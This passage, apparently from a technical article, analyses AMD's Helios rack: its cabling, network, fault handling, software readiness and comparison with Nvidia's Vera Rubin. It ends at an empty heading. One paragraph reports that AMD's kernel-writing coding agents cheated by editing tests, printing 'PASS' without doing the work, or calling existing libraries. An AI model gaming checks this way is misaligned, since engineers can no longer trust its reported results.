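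The article is inconsistent about which racks this affects. Its introduction says that up to 85% of the Helios backplane, the copper cabling at the rear, needs retiming. A later passage gives about 85% as the figure for Meta's version, which has different switches. A rough calculation supports the broader claim. If each retimer handles eight lanes, a common size, then 85% of the lanes in a standard rack require

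72 × 72 × 0.85 ÷ 8 ≈ 551 retimers

which matches "over 550" closely. According to the same article, Meta's rack has six switches of half the capacity. Those have room for only about 1,500 lanes of this speed, and 85% of them would need about 160 retimers. So the figures seem to describe the standard rack, and Azure's racks probably need the retimers as well.

Inside the switch trays, flyover cables carry the signals above the circuit board, from the connectors at the back to the switch chips. They lose less of the signal than copper tracks in the board, but they get in the way of cooling and repairs, and each is one more part that can fail during assembly. Shan and colleagues count 1,728 of them without making clear whether that is per tray or per rack. It matches a single tray if they are counting pairs of wires, since every lane needs one pair to send and another to receive:

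2 switches × 432 lanes × 2 pairs = 1,728 pairs

A whole rack would then have 10,368 pairs in its switch trays, the same number the article gives for the backplane. There could be fewer cables than pairs, because one cable can contain several pairs.

More flyover cables run inside the compute trays, where they connect the accelerators to the CPU and the network cards. The network cards alone need up to 12 of these cables, which have to fit next to the coolant tubes and power cables in a tray less than 5 cm high. Nvidia had trouble with such cables in its earlier racks and designed its 2026 compute trays without them, but it announced this too late for AMD to change Helios.

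Shan and colleagues estimate that the backplane and flyover cables cost $68,928 per rack, a little over 1% of the reported price of a Helios. Labour and lost time are likely to cost more than these parts, because a fault in one of thousands of connections can delay a finished rack.

In July 2026 Shan and colleagues also reported that backplane faults were slowing production. They based this partly on supply-chain contacts and gave neither a failure rate nor a cause, so it is hard to judge how serious the faults were. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026), which describes the network, appeared two days before the criticism and so does not address it. The best later evidence is AMD's statement in November that five customers, including Microsoft, had their first racks running. This makes a fundamental defect unlikely, but each rack could still have taken far too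 long to assemble.

### Why Helios uses Ethernet switches

UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators, which AMD and other companies launched in 2024 as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink. UALink switches, the obvious choice for a UALink rack, were not available in time for Helios. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that switches from Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that Helios might still get UALink switches if their makers delivered in the second half of the year, and described UALink over Ethernet (UALoE) as one of the alternatives.

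UALoE sends memory requests between accelerators through ordinary Ethernet switch chips. An accelerator issues a request such as "read this address" or "write these bytes there", and its interface packs the request into Ethernet traffic that the switch can forward. A general-purpose network card would need a lot of circuitry for this. AMD's interface handles only memory requests between accelerators over short cables, so it is small enough for AMD to fit 36 links into the package.

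The name UALoE is slightly misleading about the requests sent over the links. AMD writes that the links use the protocol of Infinity Fabric, its older technology for connecting chips, and ServeTheHome describes Infinity Fabric as running on top of UALoE. But xpu.pub (2026) reports that AMD "replaced Infinity Fabric with UALoE" between accelerators. These accounts can all be right if xpu.pub means the physical links, which are new, and the other two mean the requests that travel over them. The two technologies are also hard to separate because AMD contributed much of its own work to UALink.

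Ethernet made Helios possible in 2026, but it left AMD dependent on Broadcom. According to Shan and colleagues, no other company sells a switch chip of this capacity with 200-gigabit-per-second lanes. AMD makes the rack's accelerators, CPUs and network cards, but it cannot ship one without 12 switches and, it seems, more than 550 retimers from Broadcom. When a link fails in testing, engineers from both companies may have to work out whose part is at fault.

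The switch is also a poor fit for 72 accelerators, leaving 80 lanes idle. Shan and colleagues mention a future 115.2 Tb/s UALink switch with 576 lanes. It would give each accelerator exactly eight lanes per switch, so nine switches could replace twelve.

In July, Morgan thought Microsoft might start with ESUN, an industry project to adapt Ethernet to scale-up networks, in Azure's racks and move to UALink switches later. According to AMD's launch documents, published three days after his article, the standard Helios uses UALoE over Ethernet switches. TechRadar's *The AI race explodes as HPE deploys AMD’s Helios racks* reports that the computer maker HPE also uses an Ethernet network, developed with Broadcom. No UALink switch is available to buy, so Azure's first racks almost certainly use UALoE too.

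It is less clear whether they also follow ESUN. UALoE needs Ethernet switches, and ESUN is about how such switches should handle this kind of traffic, so the two are not rivals in the way Morgan's question implies. AMD says it contributed to ESUN but does not claim that Helios conforms to it. Microsoft does not appear to have said anything about the protocol. Because Helios is a reference design, Azure could have changed the switch trays, as Meta did.

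### Failures and partitions

With more than 5,000 lanes in a rack, some will fail. Because every accelerator connects to all 12 switches, the rack can route traffic around a broken link, switch chip or switch tray. If a switch tray fails, each accelerator loses two of its 12 switches, and its bandwidth falls from 1.8 to 1.5 TB/s each way. AMD says the rerouting is automatic and the job keeps running. Technicians can replace the tray later.

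This makes the reported backplane faults less serious in a working rack than in the factory. One dead link reduces an accelerator's scale-up bandwidth by about 3%. It could also slow the rest of the job, because the other accelerators may have to wait for the slowest one in an all-to-all exchange.

A failed compute tray is more serious, because the weights and working data on its four accelerators are lost. To limit the damage, an operator can divide the rack into virtual pods, groups of 4 to 72 accelerators that the network isolates from one another. A failure then stops only the pod that contains the broken tray. The trays in a pod do not need to be next to each other, so the operator can form a new pod from any free trays.

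Virtual pods also let a cloud provider rent out parts of a rack. Customers in different pods are isolated from each other but share the same switches, and AMD offers link encryption for customers who want more protection. If Azure makes each compute tray a virtual machine, even the traffic among one customer's four accelerators will pass through the shared switch trays.

An operator can split each MI455X into as many as eight partitions and assign them to separate virtual machines through SR-IOV, the same standard that Azure used to share the MI25. An eighth of an MI455X has 54 GB of memory, more than three times as much as a whole MI25. Partitions this size might suit customers with small models, but Microsoft has not announced any for Helios.

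### Vulcano and the network between racks

Traffic between racks goes through Vulcano, an 800 Gb/s network card from AMD's Pensando division. Each MI455X can have up to three. AMD advertises 43 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth per rack, a figure that assumes all three cards and counts both directions:

3 × 800 Gb/s = 2.4 Tb/s = 300 GB/s each way

300 GB/s × 2 directions × 72 accelerators ≈ 43 TB/s

Many racks will have less bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports that customers can choose two or three network cards per accelerator, and Shan and colleagues expect two to be the usual choice. Two cards give each accelerator 200 GB/s each way, or about 29 TB/s per rack when both directions are counted, as AMD does. Microsoft has not disclosed how many cards its racks have.

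With two cards, an accelerator has nine times as much bandwidth inside the rack as it has to other racks, about the same ratio as in Azure's MI300X machines. AMD has made both networks four times as fast, so bandwidth still drops by about the same factor when software crosses from one domain to another. But software has to cross much less often, because a domain contains 72 accelerators.

Vulcano spreads the packets of each data flow over all the available paths and sends fewer down any that are congested. Conventional Ethernet keeps each flow on one path, which works well for millions of small flows. AI jobs, however, produce a few enormous flows, and two of them can end up on the same path while other paths are empty. Packets that take different paths may arrive out of order, so the receiving card writes each one directly to its place in the accelerator's memory and requests again only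 those that were lost.

Because the cards do this work, the switches between racks can be ordinary ones from several makers. Morgan thinks Arista is very likely to supply Microsoft's switches. Customers can order a version of the compute tray with slots for other companies' network cards, but Microsoft's agreement specifies Pensando cards.

Shan and colleagues describe a possible cluster of about 131,000 MI455Xs, near the top of the range implied by the estimated value of Microsoft's order. Each network card splits its connection into four, so an accelerator with two cards has eight connections, one to each of eight parallel networks. Together, the networks need 6,144 Tomahawk 6 switches. Shan and colleagues estimate that scale-out equipment costs about $8,000 per accelerator, or roughly $1 billion for the cluster. The 1,820 racks would contain nearly 22,000 more Tomahawk 6 chips for scale-up,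 so Broadcom would earn a good deal from such an order even if Arista or another company built the switches between racks.

### What the CPU does

The Venice processor in each compute tray runs the operating system and the program that serves the model. It queues users' requests, turns text into tokens and launches kernels on the four accelerators. It also manages the tray's local storage, which has five flash-drive slots. Users' requests and the model's answers travel over a separate network through another Pensando chip, the 400 Gb/s Salina DPU, so they do not compete with the traffic between accelerators.

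AMD's white paper specifies a 96-core Venice CPU with a high clock speed in each tray, for a total of 1,728 cores per rack. In a pre-launch article, Morgan put the total at 4,600, assuming each tray had a 256-core chip. Morgan (2026) explains in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* that the 256-core model uses a different type of core, Zen 6c. Fewer, faster cores suit Helios because an accelerator can sit idle while the CPU prepares its next step. A 96-core Helios tray has too few cores to run Azure's 176-core HXv2 virtual machine or the larger HDv2.

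Each CPU has 1 TB of ordinary memory. Its link to each of its accelerators carries 128 GB/s in each direction, twice the speed of the equivalent link in the MI300X machine. The CPU can read accelerator memory directly over this link without software having to keep copies synchronized.

The CPU's memory can store key-value caches for users who have paused. Reloading the 43 GB cache of a 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes about a third of a second. Recomputing it would take an MI455X at least 3.6 seconds at its full rated 16-bit speed.

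A Helios rack has less spare memory for caches than AMD once planned. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier roadmaps gave each MI455X up to 1 TB of its own low-power memory in addition to HBM, or up to 72 TB per rack. The final design leaves this out, probably because memory was in short supply, so the only spare memory is the CPUs' 18 TB. Agents with long histories will fill it sooner, and operators will have to move more of the caches to flash drives or recompute them.

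### One rack and one MI300X machine

The table compares one full Helios rack with one of Azure's ND MI300X v5 machines. Bandwidths between accelerators are for one direction.

| | ND MI300X v5 machine | Helios rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the scale-up domain | 8 | 72 | 9 |
| HBM | 1.5 TB | 31 TB | 20 |
| HBM bandwidth | 42 TB/s | 1,680 TB/s | 40 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 10,500 trillion | 362,000 trillion | 35 |
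| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator | 448 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 4 |
| Bandwidth between two accelerators | 64 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 28 |
| Scale-out bandwidth per accelerator | 50 GB/s | 200 or 300 GB/s | 4 or 6 |
| CPU cores | 96 | 1,728 | 18 |
| Ordinary memory | 1.8 TB | 18 TB | 10 |

Some of these ratios are large because the rack has nine times as many accelerators. Compared with nine MI300X machines, a Helios rack has 2.25 times the HBM, 4.4 times the memory bandwidth and 3.8 times the 16-bit arithmetic speed. The bandwidth and arithmetic figures are rated speeds, and a real program will reach only part of them on either system.

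Nine separate machines would also have nine scale-up domains. A model with 10 trillion weights needs 10 TB of memory at 8 bits per weight. It would fill most of seven MI300X machines, and its tokens would constantly cross the slower network between them. The same model fits in a single Helios rack and leaves 21 TB for users' caches.

Customers who rent only part of a rack will notice less of this. If Azure sells Helios one tray at a time, the smallest virtual machine will have a little over twice the memory bandwidth of an MI300X machine but only slightly more HBM. A customer whose model needs more memory will have to rent several trays in the same rack, and Azure will have to put them in the same virtual pod.

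## Whether the software is ready

In early December 2026, developers could run models on a few MI455Xs with public software, but there was no sign that this software could spread a mixture-of-experts model across a whole Helios rack. AMD had not yet listed the chip as supported in an official ROCm release. These gaps matter less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which write much of their own software, than to most Azure customers.

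### The layers between a request and an answer

Serving a large model on Helios takes several layers of software, each of which depends on the ones above it in this table.

| Layer | Job | AMD's open software |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and compiler | Control the chip and turn kernels into its instructions | ROCm |
| Kernels | Do the arithmetic | AITER, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel |
| Serving engine | Queue requests, form batches, manage memory and choose kernels | ATOM, or AMD's versions of vLLM and SGLang |
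| Expert-spreading | Send tokens to experts on other accelerators and collect the results | MoRI-EP |
| Prefill/decode split | Process prompts on some accelerators and write answers on others | MoRI-IO |

Spreading a model's experts across accelerators matters more on Helios than on any earlier AMD system. Without it, a model uses only a few of the 72 accelerators at a time, and the fast network the operator paid for gets little use.

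The prefill/decode split solves a different problem. When one accelerator does both jobs, a long new prompt holds up every user waiting for the next token. An operator can give the two jobs to separate accelerators, but then has to move each user's key-value cache from one to the other. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1 produces about 290 MB of cache. Even the MI355X's 50 GB/s network connection can send that in about 6 milliseconds, so most of the difficulty is coordinating the machines.

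### Why the MI455X needs new kernels

An accelerator runs its threads in fixed groups, which AMD calls waves. All the threads in a wave carry out the same instruction at the same time. AMD's earlier Instinct chips had 64 threads in a wave, and the MI455X has 32, like Nvidia's chips.

Many AMD kernels are written for waves of exactly 64 threads. For example, adding up one number from each thread takes six rounds, and in the first round thread 0 adds the number that thread 32 holds. A wave on the MI455X has no thread 32, so the same code fails or gives a wrong total. A kernel that reads the wave size from the chip may only need recompiling.

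The matrix instructions have changed too. Kernels for the MI355X use MFMA instructions. According to Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, an analysis of AMD's compiler code, the MI455X instead uses WMMA, which AMD's graphics chips already had. Both chips mostly multiply matrices in tiles that give 16 × 16 = 256 results. The MI355X divides these among 64 threads, so each holds four results, while the MI455X divides them among 32, so each holds eight. Hand-written kernels that specify which thread holds which number, which are usually the fastest kernels, therefore need rewriting.

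The new design is closer to Nvidia's in other ways. Shan and colleagues call its instruction set a clone of the one in Nvidia's Hopper generation. For example, the MI455X has a unit that copies blocks of data from HBM into a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and it works almost exactly like Hopper's. xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud* (2026) notes that AMD advertised the chip's speed rather than how much easier porting models to it should be. If porting from Nvidia becomes easier, the benefit to AMD will last. In the short term, AMD has to rewrite its own best kernels and test them on both the old and the new chips. Nvidia has no such break in compatibility this year, because its Rubin accelerators keep nearly the same instruction set as Blackwell.

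### The open projects in July 2026

Shan and colleagues reviewed the public code layer by layer at the time of the Helios launch. They found that basic support for the chip was arriving quickly, but almost everything specific to a rack was missing.

PyTorch's developers had merged support for the MI455X, withdrawn it a day later and restored it the following week. No released version of PyTorch used this support yet, because it needed a newer version of ROCm. The support also left out or blocked many of the fastest matrix multiplication routines.

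The kernels were progressing fastest. Since the spring, developers had proposed well over a hundred changes for the MI455X to AITER and FlyDSL, two of AMD's kernel projects, and had closed about a quarter of them without merging. The most important kernel for Helios, which combines sending tokens to experts with the experts' arithmetic, was unfinished, and AMD had validated it for only one combination of number formats.

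Neither of the main serving engines could spread experts on the new chip:

- SGLang's developers built a version for the MI455X on 22 July but did not test it, because the project had no MI455X to run it on. It included a copy of MoRI from June, before MoRI supported the chip.
- vLLM's developers had run four models on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results. They had removed MoRI from that version.

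AMD's own engine, ATOM, was further along in splitting prefill from decode. It could already move caches over the type of link Helios uses, though AMD's full tests had not used MI455Xs. But ATOM could not spread experts across the rack either, and its published setup for the large DeepSeek-V4 model still used one eight-accelerator server.

Two days before that article, AMD had announced that PyTorch, Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled" on the MI455X. This is true if "enabled" means that models start and give correct answers on a few accelerators. The best evidence is from Hugging Face (2026), whose engineers tested 24 important model designs on a machine with four MI455Xs. After they and AMD had fixed some problems, about 99.5% of the tests passed, compared with 99.4% in Hugging Face's daily tests on the MI300. Hugging Face had not yet measured speed, and tests on four accelerators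 are weak evidence of how well the software works on 72.

AMD also reported that, in its own laboratory, the MI455X ran DeepSeek V4 Flash up to 34 times as fast as the MI355X. According to xpu.pub, the gain was as low as fourfold at some settings and largest at high speeds per user, where a bigger scale-up domain should help most. AMD's published note on the test does not specify the software or the number of accelerators used.

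### Fluent but wrong answers

Software faults can make a model's answers worse, which may be harder to notice than slowness. Shan and colleagues report such a fault on the MI355X when SGLang and MoRI spread DeepSeek R1's experts over several accelerators. The model scored about 80% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the system handled 64 requests at once, and about 94% at all the other batch sizes they tried.

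An answer should not depend on how many other people are using the service, but engines choose different kernels for different batch sizes, so a fault in one kernel can appear at only one batch size. AMD attributed the fault to rounding problems in the low-precision kernels and declined to prioritize a fix. In an earlier and much worse version of the fault, a kernel added its results to memory it had not cleared, and the model wrote fluent answers that scored zero. AMD fixed that version in June.

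The 64-request fault produces no error message, and a server will pass through that batch size whenever traffic rises or falls unless its operator knows to avoid it. The MI455X may not have this fault, since many of its kernels are new, but there has also been less time to find faults in new kernels.

This is why Shan and colleagues consider automated tests so important, especially those that block a code change until it passes. AMD had planned to have nightly public tests of vLLM and SGLang running on the MI455X by its July event. It missed that date and moved the target to October, though it still hoped for August or September. The main obstacle was a shortage of machines inside AMD. Managers had taken some from the vLLM team shortly before the event, which set back its tests on older chips as well.

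### Releases up to December

Public support has advanced slowly since then. In August, vLLM's developers included the MI455X in version 0.27.0 as early support for new hardware.

AMD now releases a new version of ROCm about every six weeks. It published version 10.0 in August, 10.1 on 5 October and 10.2 on 18 November. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) list only one added GPU, a Radeon workstation card. The newest Instinct chips in AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) are the MI350 series, which includes the MI355X.

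AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) list support for vLLM 0.32 and SGLang 0.5.21 on the MI300 and MI350 series and on several desktop GPUs, but not on the MI455X. The same goes for rocSHMEM, a library that lets accelerators send data to one another without involving the CPU. However, AMD has extended some of its performance-measuring tools and one of its matrix libraries to the new chip. Its monitoring tool can also report failed UALoE links, which connect accelerators inside a Helios rack. AMD's engineers are clearly working on the rack, but the official support list lags behind their work.

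AMD took about three months to add the MI355X to that list. It launched the chip in June 2025 and announced support in its *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes* (2025) on 16 September. By 18 November 2026, nearly four months had passed since the MI455X launched. This delay is longer, but the MI455X needs far more new code, and the next release is due around the end of December. AMD also says GPUs missing from the list may work with its nightly builds.

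As of early December, the public test runs promised for October do not seem to have started, or at least nobody has announced them. Nobody has publicly demonstrated open software spreading a model's experts across a Helios rack either. But five customers, including Microsoft, were running workloads on their first racks in November, presumably using their own code, unreleased software from AMD, or both.

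### How quickly AMD caught up on the MI355X

The main reason for optimism is the MI355X, whose software improved very quickly in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that throughput on Kimi K2.5, a large open model, rose 7.7-fold in 25 days. Part of the gain came from a very simple fix. AITER had a fast kernel for the model's attention step, which uses information from earlier tokens, but it needed 16 "heads", or parallel parts of that step, on each accelerator. Dividing the model among eight accelerators left only eight heads on each, so vLLM used a much slower kernel until developers padded the eight heads to 16.

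Other gains were even larger:

- SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports a 110.5-fold increase in throughput per accelerator in 26 days. The model used new attention methods that needed new kernels, and at launch the MI355X software could not use its 4-bit weights.
- SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports an increase of up to 19-fold in three months. The later tests also divided the model among two or four accelerators instead of eight, which affects throughput per accelerator.

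Gains this large mostly reflect how bad the software was at the start, and they shrink once the obvious gaps are gone. In vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), better use of the chip's cache and better-sized blocks of work made another model, MiniMax M3, 1.08 to 1.46 times as fast on the MI355X. Still, that model now runs about as fast on AMD's chip as on Nvidia's B200, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD customers may have to wait about a month before a new model runs well.

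Distributed inference has improved too, but it started later. Shan and colleagues date the first public AMD set-up that combined expert-spreading with the prefill/decode split to January 2026, about two years after the first for Nvidia's chips. In June, SGLang's developers began testing the split nightly on two MI355X servers. In some tests with DeepSeek R1, the split gave two to three times the throughput at the same speed per user. With other models, it often helped little or made performance worse.

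AMD has also reduced the amount of data that expert-spreading sends. LMSYS's *Win on TCO* (2026), on the MI355X, describes a version of MoRI that sends tokens to the experts as 4-bit numbers and returns the results as 8-bit numbers. For DeepSeek R1, this takes about 5 MB per token, half as much as sending 8-bit numbers and returning 16-bit ones. Using fewer bits can reduce accuracy, but LMSYS reports that scaling the 8-bit results more carefully improved accuracy by about 2%.

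These results do not automatically carry over to Helios. The kernels are different, and the MI355X was still behind Nvidia's GB200 rack by a factor of 4.7 to 5.3 on the Kimi K2.5 test. AMD's set-up in that test did not spread the model's experts across servers or split prefill from decode, and a rack-scale system depends on both. Shan and colleagues add that features that work separately on AMD's chips can fail when combined. One Kimi set-up, for instance, crashed with a memory fault.

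AMD's communication libraries are also catching up with Nvidia's. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* describes them as the largest single investment in that release. AMD aimed to bring RCCL and rocSHMEM closer to Nvidia's equivalents, partly by letting a GPU start a network transfer itself. Far fewer people work on MoRI. Shan and colleagues found that five or six engineers were responsible for almost all of its plan for the second half of 2026, which included support for Helios.

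### Open code and coding agents

CUDA's advantage over ROCm comes largely from the years engineers have spent on its kernels, libraries and tests. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, can now do some of that work. They are particularly useful on AMD's software because the compiler and most of the kernels are open source. An agent that finds a fault can trace it through the lower layers of the software and propose a fix without waiting for AMD.

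Shan and colleagues describe doing this themselves with a team they count as 2.5 engineers. When a new model came out, an agent fetched the instructions for running it, started the tests and read any error messages. With some guidance, it then looked for the cause in vLLM or SGLang and wrote a fix. Several of these fixes are now in the public projects, including one that lets AMD chips draft several tokens ahead for MiniMax M3 and check them together. They write that this pace would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

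AMD has built a similar process into ROCm. Its Hyperloom system measures where a model spends its time, has agents write faster kernels, and keeps only those that speed up the whole service. In one case on the MI355X, the rewritten kernels made the service about 22% faster. Gains stalled at about 10% for the kernels that run a model's experts.

AMD also had to stop the agents from cheating by editing the tests, printing "PASS" without doing the work, or calling an existing library instead of improving a kernel. With these safeguards, agents can produce real gains, but every candidate still has to run on a real chip. One engineer may run dozens of agents, and each needs accelerators. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD has less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia reserves for its own developers, even counting 8,000 accelerators that AMD was adding in 2026. Agents may therefore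 ease AMD's shortage of engineers while worsening its shortage of test machines. In August, AMD listed the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X, but not the MI455X, as the data-centre chips that Hyperloom runs on.

The most striking example comes from Anthropic, which agreed in July to deploy Helios racks. Tom Brown, its head of compute, described giving Claude, its own model, the goal of getting Anthropic's internal inference software to run on AMD hardware. Claude did this over a weekend, according to Shan and colleagues, who don't specify which AMD chip it was, how many accelerators the software used or how fast it ran. Getting software to run is the quickest part of a port, and making it fast enough for millions of users can take much longer. Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, so it benefits from telling this story. Still, an AI lab would be unlikely to commit to so much AMD hardware if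 it expected the port to take years.

### Who is exposed

A large lab serves a handful of models and knows which machines they will run on. It can write kernels for those models alone, test every batch size it uses and stay on a working version of the software for months. It also gets early chips and help from AMD's engineers. OpenAI, for example, is preparing its models for Helios with AMD. The large labs already spread experts and split prefill from decode on other hardware, according to Shan and colleagues, so they do not need vLLM or SGLang to do it. They still depend on AMD's driver and compiler, where a serious fault would affect everyone.

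An Azure customer usually starts with the open software. SGLang's guide to AMD GPUs refers readers to Microsoft's instructions for running DeepSeek R1 on an Azure MI300X machine. These customers want to try the newest open model with their own mix of settings, and few can repair a faulty kernel. They need the public versions to work without special treatment, and for the MI455X those versions are the least tested.

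How much this matters will depend on what Azure rents out. If each virtual machine is a single Helios tray, most open models will fit in its memory, and customers can use the single-machine software. That software is the most complete part of the open stack, and Hugging Face tested it on the same number of chips. But these customers would get little benefit from the 72-accelerator domain. Customers who rent several trays to run a larger model, or to serve more users at high speed, will need software that spreads the model's experts across them, which the open projects have not yet shown on Helios.

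Microsoft's position is closer to that of the labs, since it serves a limited number of models and has already tuned SGLang for DeepSeek on the MI300X with AMD's help. If it offers Helios through Foundry, where it installs and maintains the software, customers could use the racks without waiting for the public projects to catch up.

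## Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack compared

Helios competes mainly with the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack of 2026. Based on specifications, Helios has 50% more HBM and is 15 to 25% faster on most measures. AMD also reports a lead of up to 30% in a test it ran itself, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of both racks. Nvidia has the advantage of more mature software and special hardware for very fast answers.

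### The two racks on paper

A Vera Rubin rack has 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera CPUs, twice as many CPUs as Helios. The table uses the makers' own figures, mainly from AMD's product page for the MI455X and Nvidia's page for its rack. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The network figures count traffic in both directions.

| Per accelerator | MI455X (Helios) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | AMD's lead |
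|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 432 GB | 288 GB | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 21% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 5 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 25% |
| 8-bit arithmetic, dense | 20.1 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 15% |
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 40.3 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 15% |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 20% |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 0.4 or 0.6 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | -11% or 33% |
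| Share of the rack's CPU memory | 0.25 TB | up to 0.75 TB | -67% |
| Share of the rack's CPU cores | 24 | 44 | -45% |

Many published comparisons are out of date because Nvidia changed its figures in late October 2026. According to PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, Nvidia lowered HBM bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and scale-up bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, but raised the rack's scale-out bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. AMD's July slides (2026) had listed equal scale-up bandwidth for the two racks and 50% more scale-out bandwidth for Helios. Under the new figures, Helios has more scale-up bandwidth, but it has more scale-out bandwidth only if the buyer installs three network cards per accelerator. With the more usual two, it has slightly less.

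Nvidia's headline figure for 4-bit inference is 50 petaflops, which would put Rubin 24% ahead of the MI455X. Nvidia labels this figure "sparse", meaning the chip skips some of the multiplications. AMD compares its 40.3 petaflops with Nvidia's dense figure of 35, for which the chip performs every multiplication. The dense comparison is fairer unless a buyer knows its models can skip multiplications this way.

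Shan and colleagues consider AMD's 15% lead in arithmetic mild, given that AMD uses more silicon and makes its arithmetic dies on a newer process, and they credit Nvidia with the better chip design. The MI455X has slightly fewer transistors than Rubin, 320 billion against 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. But a chipmaker pays for silicon area and process, so the lead may cost AMD a good deal.

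### Eight fast memory stacks against twelve slower ones

The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4 and Rubin has eight. Each stack has 2,048 data lines, so at the same speed per line AMD would have 50% more bandwidth. Nvidia tried to make up the difference by running each line faster. Shan and colleagues put its target at 10.7 gigabits a second, about 40% above AMD's 7.6:

8 × 2,048 × 10.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 21,900 GB/s

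This would have left Rubin only 6% behind. But the target was well above the original HBM4 standard, so memory makers had to rework their chips, which delayed Rubin. Nvidia also needed much higher-grade parts than AMD. Shan and colleagues believed in July that the memory makers had solved the problem.

Nvidia's October figure of 19.2 TB/s is about 9.4 gigabits a second per line, still almost a quarter faster than AMD's memory. The most likely reason for the cut is a shortage of stacks that could run at 10.7 gigabits. Nvidia cut the bandwidth figure for its eight-accelerator Rubin server by more, from 176 to 130 TB/s, which would make sense if it were saving the best memory for the racks. A memory shortage can't explain the lower scale-up bandwidth, though.

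On 12 November AMD announced the MI450X, a second accelerator for Helios, with eight memory stacks and 288 GB. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, gives it the same 23.3 TB/s bandwidth as the MI455X. With a third fewer stacks, each line would have to carry 11.4 gigabits a second, more than the target Nvidia gave up. AMD has announced no price or availability date, so the bandwidth figure is best read as a target. Azure's planned machines use the MI455X.

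The MI450X also shows that AMD expects some customers not to need 432 GB.

### What the extra memory buys

The value of the extra memory depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 0.67 TB at 8 bits. Shan and colleagues estimate 290 MB of cache per 8,192 tokens. At that rate, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 GB.

Helios: (31.1 TB − 0.67 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 6,700 conversations

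Vera Rubin: (20.7 TB − 0.67 TB) ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 4,400 conversations

In practice, the accelerators' separate copies of the non-expert weights take about another 1.2 TB from either rack.

R1 is small for a rack of this size. A bigger model uses up more of Nvidia's smaller memory, so AMD's advantage grows:

| Model | Weights | Left on Helios | Left on Vera Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits | 0.7 TB | 30.4 TB | 20.0 TB | 1.5 |
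| 10 trillion weights at 4 bits | 5 TB | 26.1 TB | 15.7 TB | 1.7 |
| 10 trillion weights at 8 bits | 10 TB | 21.1 TB | 10.7 TB | 2.0 |

An operator can use all this memory only if its users accept moderate speed. When an MI455X's memory is full, the chip must read all of it at every step. That takes 18.5 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 54 tokens a second. Rubin takes 15 milliseconds, so its limit is 67 tokens a second. At higher speeds neither chip can read its full memory in time, so bandwidth becomes the limit, and AMD's advantage falls from 50% in capacity to 21% in bandwidth. Software that drafts several tokens per step raises both speed limits.

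Coding agents use memory differently. SemiAnalysis collected about three months of its own agents' traffic for a new benchmark, AgentX. The median request had 140,000 input tokens and 396 output tokens. With unlimited storage, 99.2% of the input could come from a cache. The operator therefore wants to keep the cache of every agent that is waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply.

These waiting caches don't need to be in HBM, and a Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 TB of CPU memory, compared with 18 TB in Helios. HBM and CPU memory together total about 75 TB in Nvidia's rack and 49 TB in AMD's. Nvidia's link between CPU and accelerator is also about 3.5 times as fast. But even on Helios, R1's 4.5 GB cache takes only about 35 milliseconds to move back to HBM, so the larger capacity probably matters more than the faster link.

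### AMD's claim of 30% more tokens per dollar

When it launched Helios in July, AMD (2026) claimed that it delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. AMD based the claim on modelled estimates of how fast Helios would run Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It combined the results for low, medium and high speeds per user. For Vera Rubin, it used modelled figures that Nvidia had published. Nvidia also chose this model and these lengths for its own projection that Vera Rubin will produce tokens at a tenth of the cost of its GB200 rack.

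The price side is harder to check. AMD used a projection of hourly GPU prices "based on market conditions" and published no dollar figures. TechFinitive reports that AMD also claimed up to 15% more tokens a second per accelerator. If both maximums refer to the same settings, the assumed price follows:

1.15 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.88

AMD would then be assuming that an hour on an MI455X costs about 12% less than an hour on a Rubin. Nearly half the claimed advantage would come from that lower price, and a customer paying the same price for both would get 15% more tokens per dollar with the MI455X. Microsoft owns its racks, so its cost depends on the purchase price, power and years of use. Large buyers also negotiate their own terms, and AMD has given some of them share warrants.

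The workload also has four input tokens for each output token. SemiAnalysis's agents had about 350 input tokens for each output token, nearly all of them reusable, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about those agents.

Nvidia's October cut to its advertised bandwidth helps AMD's case, because AMD's projection dates from when Nvidia still advertised 22 TB/s. Software could just as easily shift the result in Nvidia's favor.

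### Measurements up to December 2026

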